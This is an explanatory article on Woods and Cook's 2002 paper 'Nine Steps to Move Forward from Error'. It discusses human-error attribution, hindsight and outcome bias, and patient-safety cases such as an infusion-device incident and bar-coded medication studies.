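# "Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error" by David Woods and Richard Cook (2002)

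## What the paper is and where it came from

David Woods and Richard Cook published the paper *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* in the journal *Cognition, Technology & Work* in 2002 (volume 4, pages 137–144). In it, they advise people who must respond to a serious failure in a complex system such as a hospital, an airline or a power station. Woods, a professor at Ohio State University, had studied how people work with complex technology in cockpits, nuclear control rooms, spaceflight operations and critical care. Cook was a practising anaesthetist at the University of Chicago. He had worked as an engineer on operating-room monitors before becoming a doctor, according to the author notes in *Behind Human Error* (1994), by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues.

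The paper addresses "stakeholders", meaning those who operate, manage or depend on a system. After a widely publicised failure, these people ask how to improve things, and for a while they have the attention and money to do it. Woods and Cook warn that stakeholders easily get stuck on the label "human error", treating it as both an explanation of what happened and a guide to what to do next. Woods and Cook think it is neither. Their earlier chapter, *Perspectives on Human Error* (1999), says that people who settle on this label usually call for removing the individuals involved, retraining their colleagues, urging everyone to try harder, and restricting the work with more rules and automation. These measures use up the opportunity for improvement without changing the conditions that made the mistake likely.

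### The nine steps

The abstract describes the steps as maxims and corollaries that summarise research on how complex systems fail and how people contribute to safety and risk. The order below follows *9 Passos Para ir Além da Noção de Erro Humano*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides that summarises the paper. The English wording largely follows the reworked list by Woods, Dekker and colleagues in the second edition of *Behind Human Error* (2010).

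1. Pursue second stories, the fuller accounts behind the quick verdict on a failure.
2. Escape hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was.
3. Understand work as people at the sharp end of the system perform it.
4. Search for systemic vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in how the parts of a system interact.
5. Study how practice creates safety.
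6. Search for underlying patterns.
7. Examine how change will produce new vulnerabilities and paths to failure.
8. Use new technology to support and enhance human expertise.
9. Tame complexity through new forms of feedback.

### The terms behind the steps

Woods and Cook took the terms "sharp end" and "blunt end" from the psychologist James Reason. People at the sharp end deal directly with the hazardous process, such as nurses, pharmacists, pilots and plant operators. At the blunt end are the managers, regulators, funders and suppliers who set the sharp end's resources and constraints. In *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, a short primer for health care, Woods and Cook (1999) add that the blunt end's incentives and demands sometimes conflict. A hospital may ask its staff to do more operations a day and also more checks before each one. When something goes wrong, the person who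 skipped a check is easier to identify than whoever set the conflicting demands.

A first story is the quick account people give after a failure, in which they blame those closest to it. They stop looking for a cause when they reach the nearest person who could have acted differently. A second story comes from investigating further to find out what else contributed and what pressures people faced before anyone knew the outcome.

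A case from the Second World War shows the difference. In 1943 the US Army's Wright Field asked its only psychologist, Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, why pilots and copilots of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s so often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Accident reports were increasingly using the term "pilot error". Chapanis noticed that the wheel and flap controls were side by side and in most cases were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. As a quick fix, mechanics put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control. Crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting the wheels by mistake, and after the war the shaped controls became standard worldwide.

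This account comes from Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), and Woods and his co-authors quote part of it in their 2010 preface. Roscoe wrote largely from memory and correspondence and gives no counts, so "never" and "stopped" deserve some caution. The Association for Psychological Science gives the same explanation for the B-17. The comparison between aircraft makes the case persuasive, because if carelessness were the only cause, C-47 pilots should have made the same mistake.

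The case also helps explain the most theoretical claim in Woods and Cook's work, that accidents in complex systems come from several contributors, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". If an accident requires conditions A, B and C, removing any one of them prevents it, and none can cause it alone. Naming A as *the* cause is therefore a choice, since B and C were just as necessary. In the cockpits that Chapanis examined, the controls were adjacent, they felt alike, and the crew had to use one of them just after landing. According to Roscoe, the wartime fix changed only how the controls felt, which was enough to prevent the accidents.

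Larger accidents have more contributing factors. In the 1985 near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear station, Woods and colleagues count about ten machine failures and several erroneous actions. Some contributors are latent, meaning they are in the system before the accident begins. Before the major 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, a maintenance mistake had disabled the emergency feedwater system.

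Part of the claim is true of any event. A house fire, for example, needs fuel, oxygen and a spark. The more informative part is that people who run hazardous systems know many of the dangers and build several layers of defence against them, so a single fault rarely gets through, and the faults that do harm are mostly ones that happened to combine. "Necessary" is too strong for some accidents, because where either of two faults would have defeated the same safeguard, removing only one would not have prevented the accident. The practical advice still holds, because an investigation that stops at the first contributor will usually miss others that someone could have fixed.

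### The patient-safety debate

Woods and Cook developed these ideas across several industries, but they turned them into advice in American health care. In the mid-1990s several medical accidents became national news. A surgeon in Florida amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King, Betsy Lehman received an overdose of chemotherapy, and a case in Colorado led to criminal proceedings against nurses. The physician Lucian Leape had published an article on error in medicine in a leading journal in 1994, and a large conference on the subject met in California in October 1996. The American Medical Association launched the National Patient Safety Foundation in 1997. Cook sat on the foundation's board, and Woods chaired its council of safety experts.

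In December 1997 the foundation brought some 20 safety researchers and about as many health-care leaders to Chicago for a two-day workshop. The result was *A Tale of Two Stories* (1998), by Cook, Woods and Charlotte Miller. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, dates the report to 1997, but its copyright is 1998. It compares American health care with the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. In both cases, the public wanted action but nobody agreed on what to do. The report describes this as both an opportunity and a danger, since pressure to show quick progress could push hospitals into programmes that did no good or made matters worse.

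The report discusses the famous accidents alongside less famous problems that researchers had studied closely, such as bile duct injuries in keyhole gall bladder surgery. It observes that regulators revoked the surgeon's licence in the wrong-leg case to "send a message". But the risk of operating on the wrong side exists because the human body is symmetrical, and hospitals already had defences against it. Cook and Woods thought it more useful to ask why those defences had not kept working. They could not answer that for this case because health care had no independent investigators like those who examine air crashes, and the workshop had to rely mostly on newspaper reports.

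### What the authors had already written

Most of the nine steps were in print in some form by the end of 1999. The 1994 edition of *Behind Human Error*, a report for the US military's ergonomics information centre, already treats "human error" as the starting point of an investigation. In *Characteristics of Patient Safety* (1998), Woods and Cook reduced their view to five principles on two pages. The primer followed in September 1999.

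| Step in 2002 | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Second stories | Cook and Woods, 1998: the contrast that organises the whole report |
| Hindsight bias | Woods and colleagues, 1994: one of the book's three main themes |
| Work at the sharp end | Woods and Cook, 1998: progress "begins with understanding technical work" |
| Systemic vulnerabilities | Cook and Woods, 1998: what second stories bring to light |
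| How practice creates safety | Woods and Cook, 1999: a section on "Creating Safety" |
| Underlying patterns | Woods and colleagues, 1994: the surface form of an error against its deeper type |
| Change and new paths to failure | Woods and Cook, 1999: nearly the same sentence |
| Technology that supports expertise | Woods and colleagues, 1994: a chapter on the clumsy use of computers |
| Feedback | Cook and Woods, 1998: feedback as the means of recognising vulnerabilities |

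Step seven has the closest match. It differs by only a few words from the primer's advice to examine how "unintended effects of economic, organizational and technological change" can produce new vulnerabilities and paths to failure. The primer also gives a reason for acting early: a system that is already changing is easier and cheaper to correct.

The 2002 paper mainly added a new format, an ordered set of instructions for someone dealing with a failure. Woods and Cook had already felt the need for such instructions. The 1994 book opens with a parable in which an operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. "Enlightened people" explain that the fault lies with managers and designers. When the managers and designers ask what they should do differently next time, and how anyone knows that the fixes will be worth their cost, the enlightened people hesitate. The nine steps respond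 to the first question. Answering the second requires evidence about results, which a list of maxims cannot provide by itself.

### The ten-step version and the meanings of "error"

The second edition of *Behind Human Error* ends with ten steps, the first of which is new: "Recognize that human error is an attribution." An attribution is a judgement people make afterwards about why something happened. Woods and colleagues argue that "human error" is one way of telling the story, so others are possible, and it is fair to ask who gains from stopping at this one. They recognise that this story is appealing because it is short, comforting and cheap. An organisation need only retrain or dismiss a few people, and officials can show the public that they have acted.

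The list shortens the last step to "Tame complexity". This looks more like an abbreviation than a revision, since Darby's 2011 review for the Flight Safety Foundation, *The View From the Sharp End*, gives the step as "Tame complexity with new forms of feedback".

The same chapter distinguishes three senses of the word "error", which people switch between without noticing. The word can mean the cause of a failure, as in "this event was due to human error", the harm itself, as when someone calls a transplant mix-up an error, or a departure from some standard of good practice, whether or not anyone was harmed. Treating error as a cause ends the inquiry too soon, and it sorts actions into errors and non-errors even though the same habits produce good results on most days. Using "error" to mean harm only gives preventable harm a second name. Whether something counts as a departure depends on which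 standard one picks, and written procedures are a poor choice because workers who follow every rule exactly can bring a transport system to a halt, which is why "working to rule" is a form of industrial protest.

Woods and Cook conclude from this that counting errors is misleading. A finer standard yields more errors than a coarser one, and they report that some organisations changed their standards because the count was too high, or to prove that a new programme was working. Surveys had attributed 70 to 75 per cent of anaesthetic incidents to the human element, and over 70 per cent of aviation incidents to the crew. Woods and Cook argue that such figures reflect where investigators stopped looking at least as much as how people performed.

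Others in the field did settle on a definition. *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's report from the same period, adopted James Reason's definition of an error as a planned series of mental or physical acts that fails to achieve its intended result for reasons other than chance. This definition measures people against their own plan, so it needs no outside standard. But an investigator still has to reconstruct the plan, usually already knowing the outcome.

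Woods and colleagues call counting errors "futile", which goes further than their own argument. They accept that a tally can mean something if the standard behind it is stated, and they don't object to recording particular kinds of harm, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug. Chapanis's inquiry began because somebody had noticed that one mistake kept happening on certain aircraft, and its absence on the C-47 pointed to the answer. Counting one well-described event under different conditions is a good way to start looking for a second story. The objection to counting is much stronger when a single total combines a misread dial, a wrong diagnosis and a skipped check.

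## Steps one to four: investigating a failure

The first four steps deal with a single failure. A case in *A Tale of Two Stories*, which Cook and Woods published four years before the list, shows how they fit together. During heart surgery, an infusion device delivered a drug that lowers blood pressure when nobody meant to give it. The device is a computerised machine that controls how fast a drug drips from a bag into a vein. The anaesthesia team noticed the patient's blood pressure falling and corrected it with other drugs, and the patient suffered no lasting harm.

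### Step one: pursue second stories

The manufacturer and the hospital's senior practitioners attributed the incident to operator error. One reaction was that "you can't make devices completely idiotproof". Many of their colleagues agreed that the device had quirks, but thought their own skill and attention would keep them out of trouble.

This helps to explain why first stories appeal to people. If one careless person caused an accident, careful people elsewhere need not change anything. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research, suggest two more general reasons. People often seize on the first cause that comes to mind, which tends to be somebody's deliberate action rather than a mechanical fault. They also dislike thinking that outcomes depend on chance. Horror at the result cannot fully explain the appeal, because in this case the patient recovered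 and people still blamed the user.

The remedies that usually follow a first story are mostly weak. More vigilance would have done little here, because this team was already watching the patient closely and had checked the devices for faults. New rules can be too narrow. After several well-known drug accidents, hospitals added checks for the particular drug involved, but Cook and Woods point out that the hazard sometimes extends to any drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose.

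Many health-care leaders also wanted more incident reports, because many people believed that staff reported fewer than 5 per cent of qualifying incidents. But the reports on this device in the government's database contained little more than entries such as "user reports problem; cannot duplicate problem". More reports like these would not have helped anyone find the fault.

Weak remedies are still common. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, cite several reviews of the recommendations investigators make after serious incidents in health care. Most were reminders, new or rewritten policies, or retraining. Few dealt with things like equipment design.

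### Step two: escape hindsight bias

Anyone who knows that the drug was running freely will find it hard to see how the team missed it, but the team had different information. The patient's blood pressure was rising, so the anaesthetist started a device the team had set up earlier to control it. The device sounded an alarm and displayed a message that no drug was flowing. A doctor on the team found that the valves between the devices and the patient were closed, and opened them. By then the pressure had fallen, so nobody restarted the device, which as far as they knew had never delivered any drug.

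The team had assembled the device in a way that let the drug flow freely, and only the closed valves had been holding it back. As the patient's blood pressure kept falling, the team treated it and checked the devices again. The display on this one showed that it was not running. They pressed its off button anyway, which cut the power but did not block the flow. The foil that protected the drug from light also hid the fluid level in the bag, and a sensor covered the chamber where they might have seen the drug dripping. They discovered what had happened only when they began preparing another infusion and noticed that the bag was empty.

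Two biases can distort a judgement of this team. Hindsight bias affects how predictable an outcome seems, while outcome bias affects how good or bad a decision seems. Suppose a driver parks on a slope without using the handbrake, and the car rolls into someone. Observers show hindsight bias if they now consider the accident more likely than they would have beforehand. They show outcome bias if they condemn this driver more than one who did the same thing but whose car didn't roll.

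Woods and Cook describe the early experiments on hindsight bias and outcome bias in their 1999 chapter. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people about historical events and asked them to estimate how likely various outcomes had been. People who were also told the actual outcome rated it as more likely than people who weren't, even though he had told them to ignore it. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anaesthetists to review cases with identical care but different patient outcomes. The reviewers tended to rate the care as substandard when the patient had done badly and as acceptable otherwise.

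In a later experiment described by Roese and Vohs, people repeatedly estimated how likely an outcome was as events unfolded, and afterwards tried to recreate their estimates. They remembered the pattern well but thought they had become confident earlier than they had. An investigator who makes the same mistake will think that the team should have suspected the device sooner.

In their 1999 primer, Woods and Cook describe an experiment in which two groups judge the same performance, but only one group hears that it ended badly. The experiment is about outcome bias, but they call it hindsight bias. Their chapter from the same year defines both terms, and a footnote there explains that they use "hindsight bias" broadly, for all the ways knowing the outcome can mislead a reviewer. The broad label is convenient, but evidence for one bias is not evidence for the other, and a remedy for one may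 not work on the other.

Lea and colleagues tested whether outcome bias affects how people respond to an investigation. They wrote three incidents based on real ones, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, and supplied an investigation's findings for each. Each incident had three versions with the same events and findings, but the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died. The 212 participants (100 members of the public, 71 health-care staff and 41 experts in patient safety) each judged all three incidents, one with each outcome, in random order. For each incident, they could choose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

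| Patient's outcome | Staff responsibility (1–5) | Avoidability (1–5) | Importance of investigating (1–5) | Punitive recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No or low harm | 2.99 | 4.02 | 4.09 | 42 of 808 |
| Severe harm | 3.16 | 3.98 | 4.48 | 45 of 793 |
| Death | 3.25 | 3.98 | 4.73 | 67 of 851 |

When the patient died, participants held the staff more responsible and chose more punishment, although the staff had done nothing different. They rated avoidability at about 4 whatever the outcome. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may explain why these ratings were so high, but their study cannot show this because every participant knew how the incident had ended.

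The effect on responsibility was small. The difference of 0.26 between no harm and death is about a fifteenth of the scale's range, and the gap between the public and the experts was three to four times as large. Punitive recommendations remained rare, and the overall balance between recommendations aimed at individuals and those aimed at the system did not change significantly. Lea and colleagues reply that small effects can add up, because the same bias may influence decisions about whether to investigate, whom to hold responsible and what to recommend. That is plausible, but they measured single judgements by individuals, not whole investigations.

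The participants were recruited through Twitter/X, and 78 per cent were women, so they may not represent the people who investigate incidents. The cases were invented and came with the investigation already finished, whereas real investigators decide what evidence to collect. That gives the bias more chances to affect their conclusions, but they also spend much longer on each case.

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without removing it. They have better evidence that the bias remains than that it shrinks. Experts held staff less responsible overall, with average ratings of 2.82 for clinical experts and 2.66 for other experts, against 3.67 for the public. But this doesn't show that the outcome swayed experts less, and the main article reports no test of that. The share of the 41 experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 15 per cent after no or low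 harm to 24 per cent after a death, a difference of only four people. Among the public it rose by about the same amount, from 25 to 34 per cent.

Simply knowing about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it, according to Motavalli and Nestel (2016) in *Complexity in simulation-based education*. They found consistent support for only one approach, working out how events could have gone differently. In a 1988 experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors learned which of several possible diagnoses had proved correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Two or three alternatives are enough, and people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable.

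In the infusion case, an investigator might ask what would have happened if the patient's pressure had never risen. The valves could have stayed closed, and the assembly mistake would probably have gone unnoticed. The way investigators present evidence can also affect hindsight bias. In an experiment on a road accident, an animated reconstruction more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram.

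These experiments measured estimates of likelihood, not the quality of accident investigations. A more direct remedy for outcome bias would be to hide the patient's outcome from whoever assesses the care. Lea and colleagues mention this and independent checking of the conclusions as ideas for researchers to test.

### Step three: understand work at the sharp end

Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that investigators who start from the outcome may never learn why people's actions made sense at the time. To find out, the researchers in the infusion case watched staff set up, test and use the devices. Teams used several at once, and each was complicated to assemble. Staff sometimes assembled one wrongly without causing harm, because the other conditions for an accident were missing. They also assembled the devices well before they needed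 the drug, so a mistake could stay hidden for some time.

Some practitioners had developed their own precautions, which an investigator would not learn about from the manual. One assembled all the devices before the patient arrived and ran them at a high rate into a bucket for several minutes. If no alarms went off, the practitioner turned the rates down and switched the devices off until the operation.

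The Brazilian slides that summarise Woods and Cook's 2002 paper give three corollaries to this step. One is to look for the sources of success, because success and failure have the same sources. When a device signals that nothing is flowing, opening a closed valve is normally the right response, but in this accident it released the drug. An investigator who knows only about the accident might forbid an action that usually solves the problem.

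Investigators should also look for what makes problems difficult. Cook and Woods cite a study by Dominguez and colleagues on keyhole gall bladder surgery. Surgeons sometimes cut the bile duct because they mistake it for something else, so telling them not to cut it doesn't help. They can switch to open surgery for a better view, but the patient then has more pain and a longer recovery. Dominguez and colleagues showed 20 surgeons and trainees a video of a difficult operation and asked how comfortable they felt continuing without switching. Their comments revealed which visual cues raised doubts, and this suggested better visual aids and training on hard cases.

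The last corollary is to avoid the psychologist's fallacy, William James's name for an observer's mistaking their own view of a situation for that of the person in it. Woods and Cook's 1999 chapter describes three assumptions that lead reviewers into this kind of mistake:

- People who know a fact will remember it whenever it matters.
- People will notice any important information that is physically available.
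- The goal that turned out to matter most was obviously the most important one at the time.

The infusion team had the emptying bag in front of them, but foil hid its contents and the display showed no flow.

Woods and Cook start from "local rationality", the assumption that people act sensibly given their knowledge, attention and competing goals. This assumption is useful because it leads an investigator to look for whatever would explain a puzzling action. Woods and Cook accept that behaviour can be rational in this sense and still be mistaken.

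### Step four: search for systemic vulnerabilities

A week after the first incident, another device of the same kind delivered a drug unexpectedly, this time with a senior practitioner using it. The screen was blank, as if the device were off, which everyone had thought impossible. The researchers took the device away to study it. They varied the set-up of a second device until it behaved the same way, with a video camera running and the manufacturer's representative present. Two more incidents followed during the research. Replacing the first user would not have prevented any of the later incidents.

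According to the slides, safety is a property of systems and not of their parts, so an investigator cannot find it by examining each part separately. The danger came from the combination of a wrongly assembled device and open valves, either of which would have been harmless alone.

The same applies to reliability. Woods and Cook quote a study by Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, who looked for what made British air traffic control reliable. The equipment failed regularly during several months of their fieldwork, the rules could not cover every situation, and the controllers made mistakes like anyone else. The researchers concluded that the controllers made the system reliable by the way they worked together.

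Parts still matter, and the researchers' proposed remedy for the infusion problem was a better device, with a control that visibly stopped the flow and a display of what the device had been doing over time. They designed it as a demonstration. Cook and Woods give no incident rates before and after a change, so the case supports the diagnosis more strongly than the remedy.

Much of the redesign would help users notice trouble early. Woods and Cook consider this essential because people in a complex system will always make some mistakes, and safety depends on catching them before they do harm. In blood transfusion, for example, laboratory technicians test a patient's blood for antibodies that could react with donated blood. In research that Cook and Woods describe, practising technicians got nearly half of the answers wrong on some difficult kinds of case. Yet few patients seem to suffer as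 a result, far fewer than an investigator who knew only the error rate would expect. Technicians later mix the chosen blood with the patient's serum, which reveals many of the mismatches, and some of the remaining ones cause no noticeable harm.

In the infusion case, the team controlled the patient's blood pressure long before they found out why it was falling. Woods and Cook note in their chapter that it usually takes someone with a fresh view to correct a team's mistaken diagnosis. A hospital could therefore improve recovery by making it easier to call in a colleague, as well as by buying better devices.

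### Two objections

Investigators also put together second stories after the event, but Woods and Cook say they can reduce bias by using methods that depend less on knowing the outcome. In the infusion study, researchers interviewed the participants within hours, observed ordinary operations and tested the device in a laboratory. The laboratory tests could check whether the device can deliver a drug while its screen is blank, regardless of what happened to the patient.

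The researchers had also found that the device behaved erratically in transit, and they predicted that this would cause problems when staff moved patients to intensive care. A patient later became unstable during such a move while one of the devices was in use. A summary table in *A Tale of Two Stories* lists the device's problems as a contributor, but the main text says that nobody could determine what part the device had played, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

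Their answer works well for facts about equipment but less well for deciding which facts matter. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias. A persuasive second story, in which many contributors lead neatly to an accident, could make the accident seem inevitable. Designers and managers would then look negligent for not foreseeing it, although they did not know the outcome either. An investigator can guard against this by checking how often the same conditions were present when nothing went wrong.

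The other objection is that investigators have no clear place to stop. Cook (1999) complains that an investigation "normally stops with error", but every contributor behind the error has its own causes. One case in Woods and Cook's chapter is an airliner crash at Dryden, Ontario, where a pilot took off with ice on the wings. The rules prohibited de-icing with an engine running. He could not shut the engines down because the auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment to restart them. He had stopped there for fuel only because the airline had overruled his plan to leave some passengers behind and fly direct. The official investigators also examined the airline's parent company, which had stayed out of safety matters, and a regulator that had lost staff and money. Their report filled four volumes, and they could still have asked who had cut the regulator's budget and why.

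Woods and Cook give no rule for when to stop investigating, but their reasoning suggests one. They object to blaming individuals because the same conditions will affect whoever replaces them, and they want investigations to show where an organisation should invest. An investigator could stop after finding conditions that would lead another competent person into error and that somebody has the power to change.

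The infusion researchers stopped at about this point. They do not discuss why the manufacturer designed the device that way or why the hospital bought it. They had already spent nearly nine months on the work without funding. But they were also specialists in how people interact with computers, and they found the problem in that interaction. A specialist in purchasing or staffing might have followed the same rule and stopped somewhere else.

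## Steps five to nine: learning from ordinary work and managing change

The infusion researchers learned a lot from operations in which nothing went wrong. The remaining five steps build on this and cover both everyday work and the effects of changes an organisation has yet to make.

### Step five: study how practice creates safety

In their 2010 book, Woods and colleagues say they think that trouble is common in hazardous work and that practitioners usually deal with it before it does harm. According to Woods and Cook's 1999 primer, people do this by adapting general procedures to particular cases, anticipating hazards, working around obstacles, and noticing and correcting misunderstandings. After an accident, though, people often say that the system is safe and that one part of it failed. If that part was a person, they conclude that the system needs protection from unreliable people. Woods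 and colleagues call this notion "almost irresistible" but say that studies of complex systems do not support it.

Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, describe a nurse doing several of these things at once. His ward was short of staff when a patient arrived with continuing chest pain. A doctor ordered two urgent drugs by computer but did not tell him. The nurse expected such an order and checked the software that lists the drugs due for each patient, but it hid orders until a pharmacist had verified them. He found both orders in another program, borrowed one of the drugs from another patient's drawer and gave it to his patient.

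Someone who studied only accidents would never hear about this. But the nurse also bypassed the pharmacist's check for allergies and dangerous combinations, and if the patient had reacted badly, an investigator might have called the bypass a violation. The nurse couldn't record the dose until the order appeared on his screen, so the record showed that he gave it several hours later than he had. Because of that, a nurse on the next shift could have delayed the following dose.

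Step five is to watch ordinary work, but it does not explain how to decide which improvisations to support and which to stop. In this case the answer is fairly clear. Patterson and colleagues recommend letting nurses see pending orders more easily and make notes about drugs that are not on the screen. Other cases will be harder, partly because people stop noticing their own adaptations once these become routine.

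Safety comes from equipment as well as people. In the factory fire that Woods and Cook use to explain their next step, automatic equipment put out the flames.

### Step six: search for underlying patterns

Woods and Cook describe failures with two terms from biology, phenotype (an organism's visible traits) and genotype (its genes), according to the Brazilian slides on their 2002 paper. The phenotype of a failure is its surface description, such as which drug or machine it involved. The genotype is the deeper pattern in how people and organisations coordinated information and actions as the situation developed, and failures that look unrelated can share it.

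Woods and colleagues retell the case of an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer where two vials with yellow labels and yellow caps sat side by side. One held a drug that paralyses the patient for surgery, and the other held the drug that reverses the paralysis. The anaesthetist took the wrong one. The patient came to no harm, but colleagues turned out to have made the same mistake without speaking up about the danger. Chapanis had found a similar pattern in the wheel and flap controls of wartime aircraft. Recognising a pattern doesn't guarantee a remedy, though. Woods and colleagues note that anaesthetists have long known about such mix-ups and that quick solutions have not worked.

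In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods examine why organisations miss these patterns. They describe a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance on a machine in a large high-technology factory. Safety systems shut off the chemicals and put out the fire. Nobody was hurt, but the incident may have cost more than a million dollars. The company's investigators found that the chemical lines were labelled outside the machine but not inside, where the maintenance took place. The company quickly fixed this and other local faults.

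Cook and Woods, whom the company had brought in as consultants, found a more general problem. The rules required two workers for most procedures, so that one could watch for the other's mistakes. But one sometimes had to read instructions from a screen while the other carried them out, and for some tasks they stood on opposite sides of the machine. The workers also had to do several procedures at once and work out how to combine the checklists.

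A very similar fire had occurred earlier that year at one of the company's plants abroad. The formal report was slow to arrive, and one recommendation after the second fire was to circulate reports faster. But staff at the American plant had heard about the first fire informally almost immediately. They decided it "couldn't happen here" because the other plant was in a different country, used a slightly different model of the machine and had different systems for containing fires. Local workers also assumed that those abroad were less skilled and careful. After the local fire, people on other shifts said the same about the shift involved. Cook and Woods found no evidence for this, and one of the workers involved was among the more skilled.

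Woods and Cook use "distancing through differencing" to mean dismissing an accident by concentrating on how it differs from one's own situation. Some differences do matter, and no factory can treat every accident elsewhere as its own. Woods and colleagues suggest taking each contributor to the accident and looking for something similar in one's own workplace, which people could almost follow as a procedure. This also offers a way to judge differences. If an accident needs several conditions, a difference is reassuring when it removes one of them. Better equipment for containing fires, for example, may limit the damage, but it does not stop a fire from starting.

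Two employees reasoned in this way after the local fire. A manager noticed that the company's strict rules for handling the chemical in tanks and pipes did not apply inside the machine, and proposed extending them so that workers would clear the chemical out before maintenance. An engineer suggested checking the labels everywhere the company used or transported the chemical. Cook and Woods do not report whether fires became rarer afterwards. Their case shows how people dismissed a warning, but it does not establish that heeding the warning would have prevented the second fire.

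### Step seven: examine how change will produce new vulnerabilities

Earlier improvements had made it easier to dismiss the warning. Fires involving this chemical had once been fairly common, but better equipment and procedures had made them rare. Most of the people who remembered them had become managers, and many of the workers now handling the chemical had never seen one.

Woods and Cook think improvements can also disappear more directly, when managers use the slack a new technology creates to get more done. Their "law of stretched systems" comes from a remark by the researcher Larry Hirschhorn at the 1997 Chicago workshop, which they quoted the following year: "every system operates, always at its capacity". Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that halves the time an examination takes. The hospital could give staff more time for checks or book twice as many patients. If money is tight,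 it will probably book more patients, and staff will be as rushed as before.

"Always" is too strong, because the chemical factory's fires had become less frequent over many years despite heavy pressure to produce. Woods and Cook are more cautious in their primer, where they write only that the benefits "may be consumed" in this way. Testing even this weaker claim would require measuring output and spare capacity before and after an improvement, and Woods and Cook give no such measurements.

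Change under pressure also tends to increase coupling, meaning that the parts of a system depend more closely on one another. This can make work more efficient, but people have more to take into account, and a problem in one part more easily causes problems in others. Patterson and colleagues saw an example when hospitals introduced bar codes for drugs. Previously, a doctor could order a gradually decreasing dose in a single typed note, which a pharmacist estimated he could verify in under a minute. With bar codes, each dose needed an order that the scanner could match, and the researchers watched a pharmacist spend 17 minutes replacing one such note with 14 new orders. The pharmacist then had to hope the doctor would not change them back, as had happened before when a doctor didn't understand the reason for the new format.

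Woods and Cook consider a period of change the cheapest time to look for such problems. They also consider it a good time to learn how the work is really done, since people have to adjust habits they normally take for granted. But organisations most need to look for risks when they are under heavy pressure to produce, which is when they can least spare the time and resources. Woods made this point about NASA after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, in Ohio State University's *Hindsight bias could hide real lessons of Columbia accident report, expert says*.

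This step comes closest of the last five to a full procedure. An organisation can observe the work before a change, use research on similar changes to predict what might go wrong, and then watch how people adapt. Patterson and colleagues did this with bar codes.

### Step eight: use new technology to support human expertise

According to the slides, Woods and Cook argue that a computer can help and hinder at the same time, and that people and computers should be treated as one system doing one job. They are replying to the view that computers reduce errors simply by replacing human effort, which people often assume. A bar-code check, for instance, depends on both the software and the nurse. If a nurse scans a wristband that is lying on a table, the drug can go to the wrong person even though the software matches the numbers correctly.

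Woods and Cook call technology "clumsy" when it makes the difficult parts of a job harder. It may require attention when people are busiest, or act without showing them what it has done. Using technology skilfully begins with finding out what experts do well and what makes their work difficult. Pilots, for example, keep their attention free during take-off by moving other tasks to quieter periods. Bar-code systems, by contrast, require nurses to scan during some of their busiest periods.

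This tells designers what to study, but not what to build. Researchers still have to measure whether a technology with clumsy features does more good than harm.

### Testing the advice on bar-coded drugs

The US Veterans Health Administration required all its hospitals to introduce bar-coded medication by 2000. A nurse scans the patient's wristband, and a laptop on the drug trolley lists the drugs that are due. The nurse then scans each drug, and the software records it as given or warns of a mismatch.

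Patterson observed seven nurses for 21 hours at one hospital before the change, and 26 nurses for 60 hours at three hospitals afterwards. She and her colleagues analysed 67 episodes and identified five side effects.

| Side effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Confusing automatic actions | The software removed a delayed chemotherapy drug from the list |
| Weaker coordination with doctors | All seven trainee doctors in a focus group said they did not routinely check drug orders in the new system |
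| Shortcuts at busy times | Every nurse typed in at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband |
| Priority for monitored tasks | Nurses became anxious about having to explain late doses |
| Less flexibility | The 17-minute replacement of a single order |

The nurses often had good reasons for their shortcuts. Some wristbands did not scan reliably, and wheeling a large trolley to the bed could wake the patient. When the software had removed a drug, the nurses noticed and eventually gave it.

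This kind of study can show how a new system might lead to harm, but not how often it does or whether patients are safer overall. In nine of the 67 episodes, the software detected a mismatch between the intended drug and the one scanned. In one, it failed to detect that the nurse had the wrong patient. The researchers selected the episodes because they were interesting, so these figures are not rates. Patterson also made all the observations herself, guided by five ideas from earlier research, including workload and surprises caused by automation. The side effects match those ideas closely, so an observer with different interests might have found different side effects. Despite the side effects, the researchers told Relias Media, in *Medication bar codes can work but problems persist*, that they generally viewed the system as successful.

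Measuring the overall effect requires comparing error rates with and without bar codes. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, compared hospital units before and after the units introduced bar codes with an electronic drug record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses, and two clinicians judged which errors could have caused harm. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration* is a later before-and-after study of a hospital that introduced both scanning and automated packaging of individual doses.

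| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar codes and electronic record | Errors in giving drugs, except timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Bar codes and electronic record | Potentially harmful errors, except timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Bar codes and electronic record | Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0% |
| Bar codes and automated dispensing | Errors in giving drugs | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Bar codes and automated dispensing | Potentially harmful errors | 3.0% | 0.3% |

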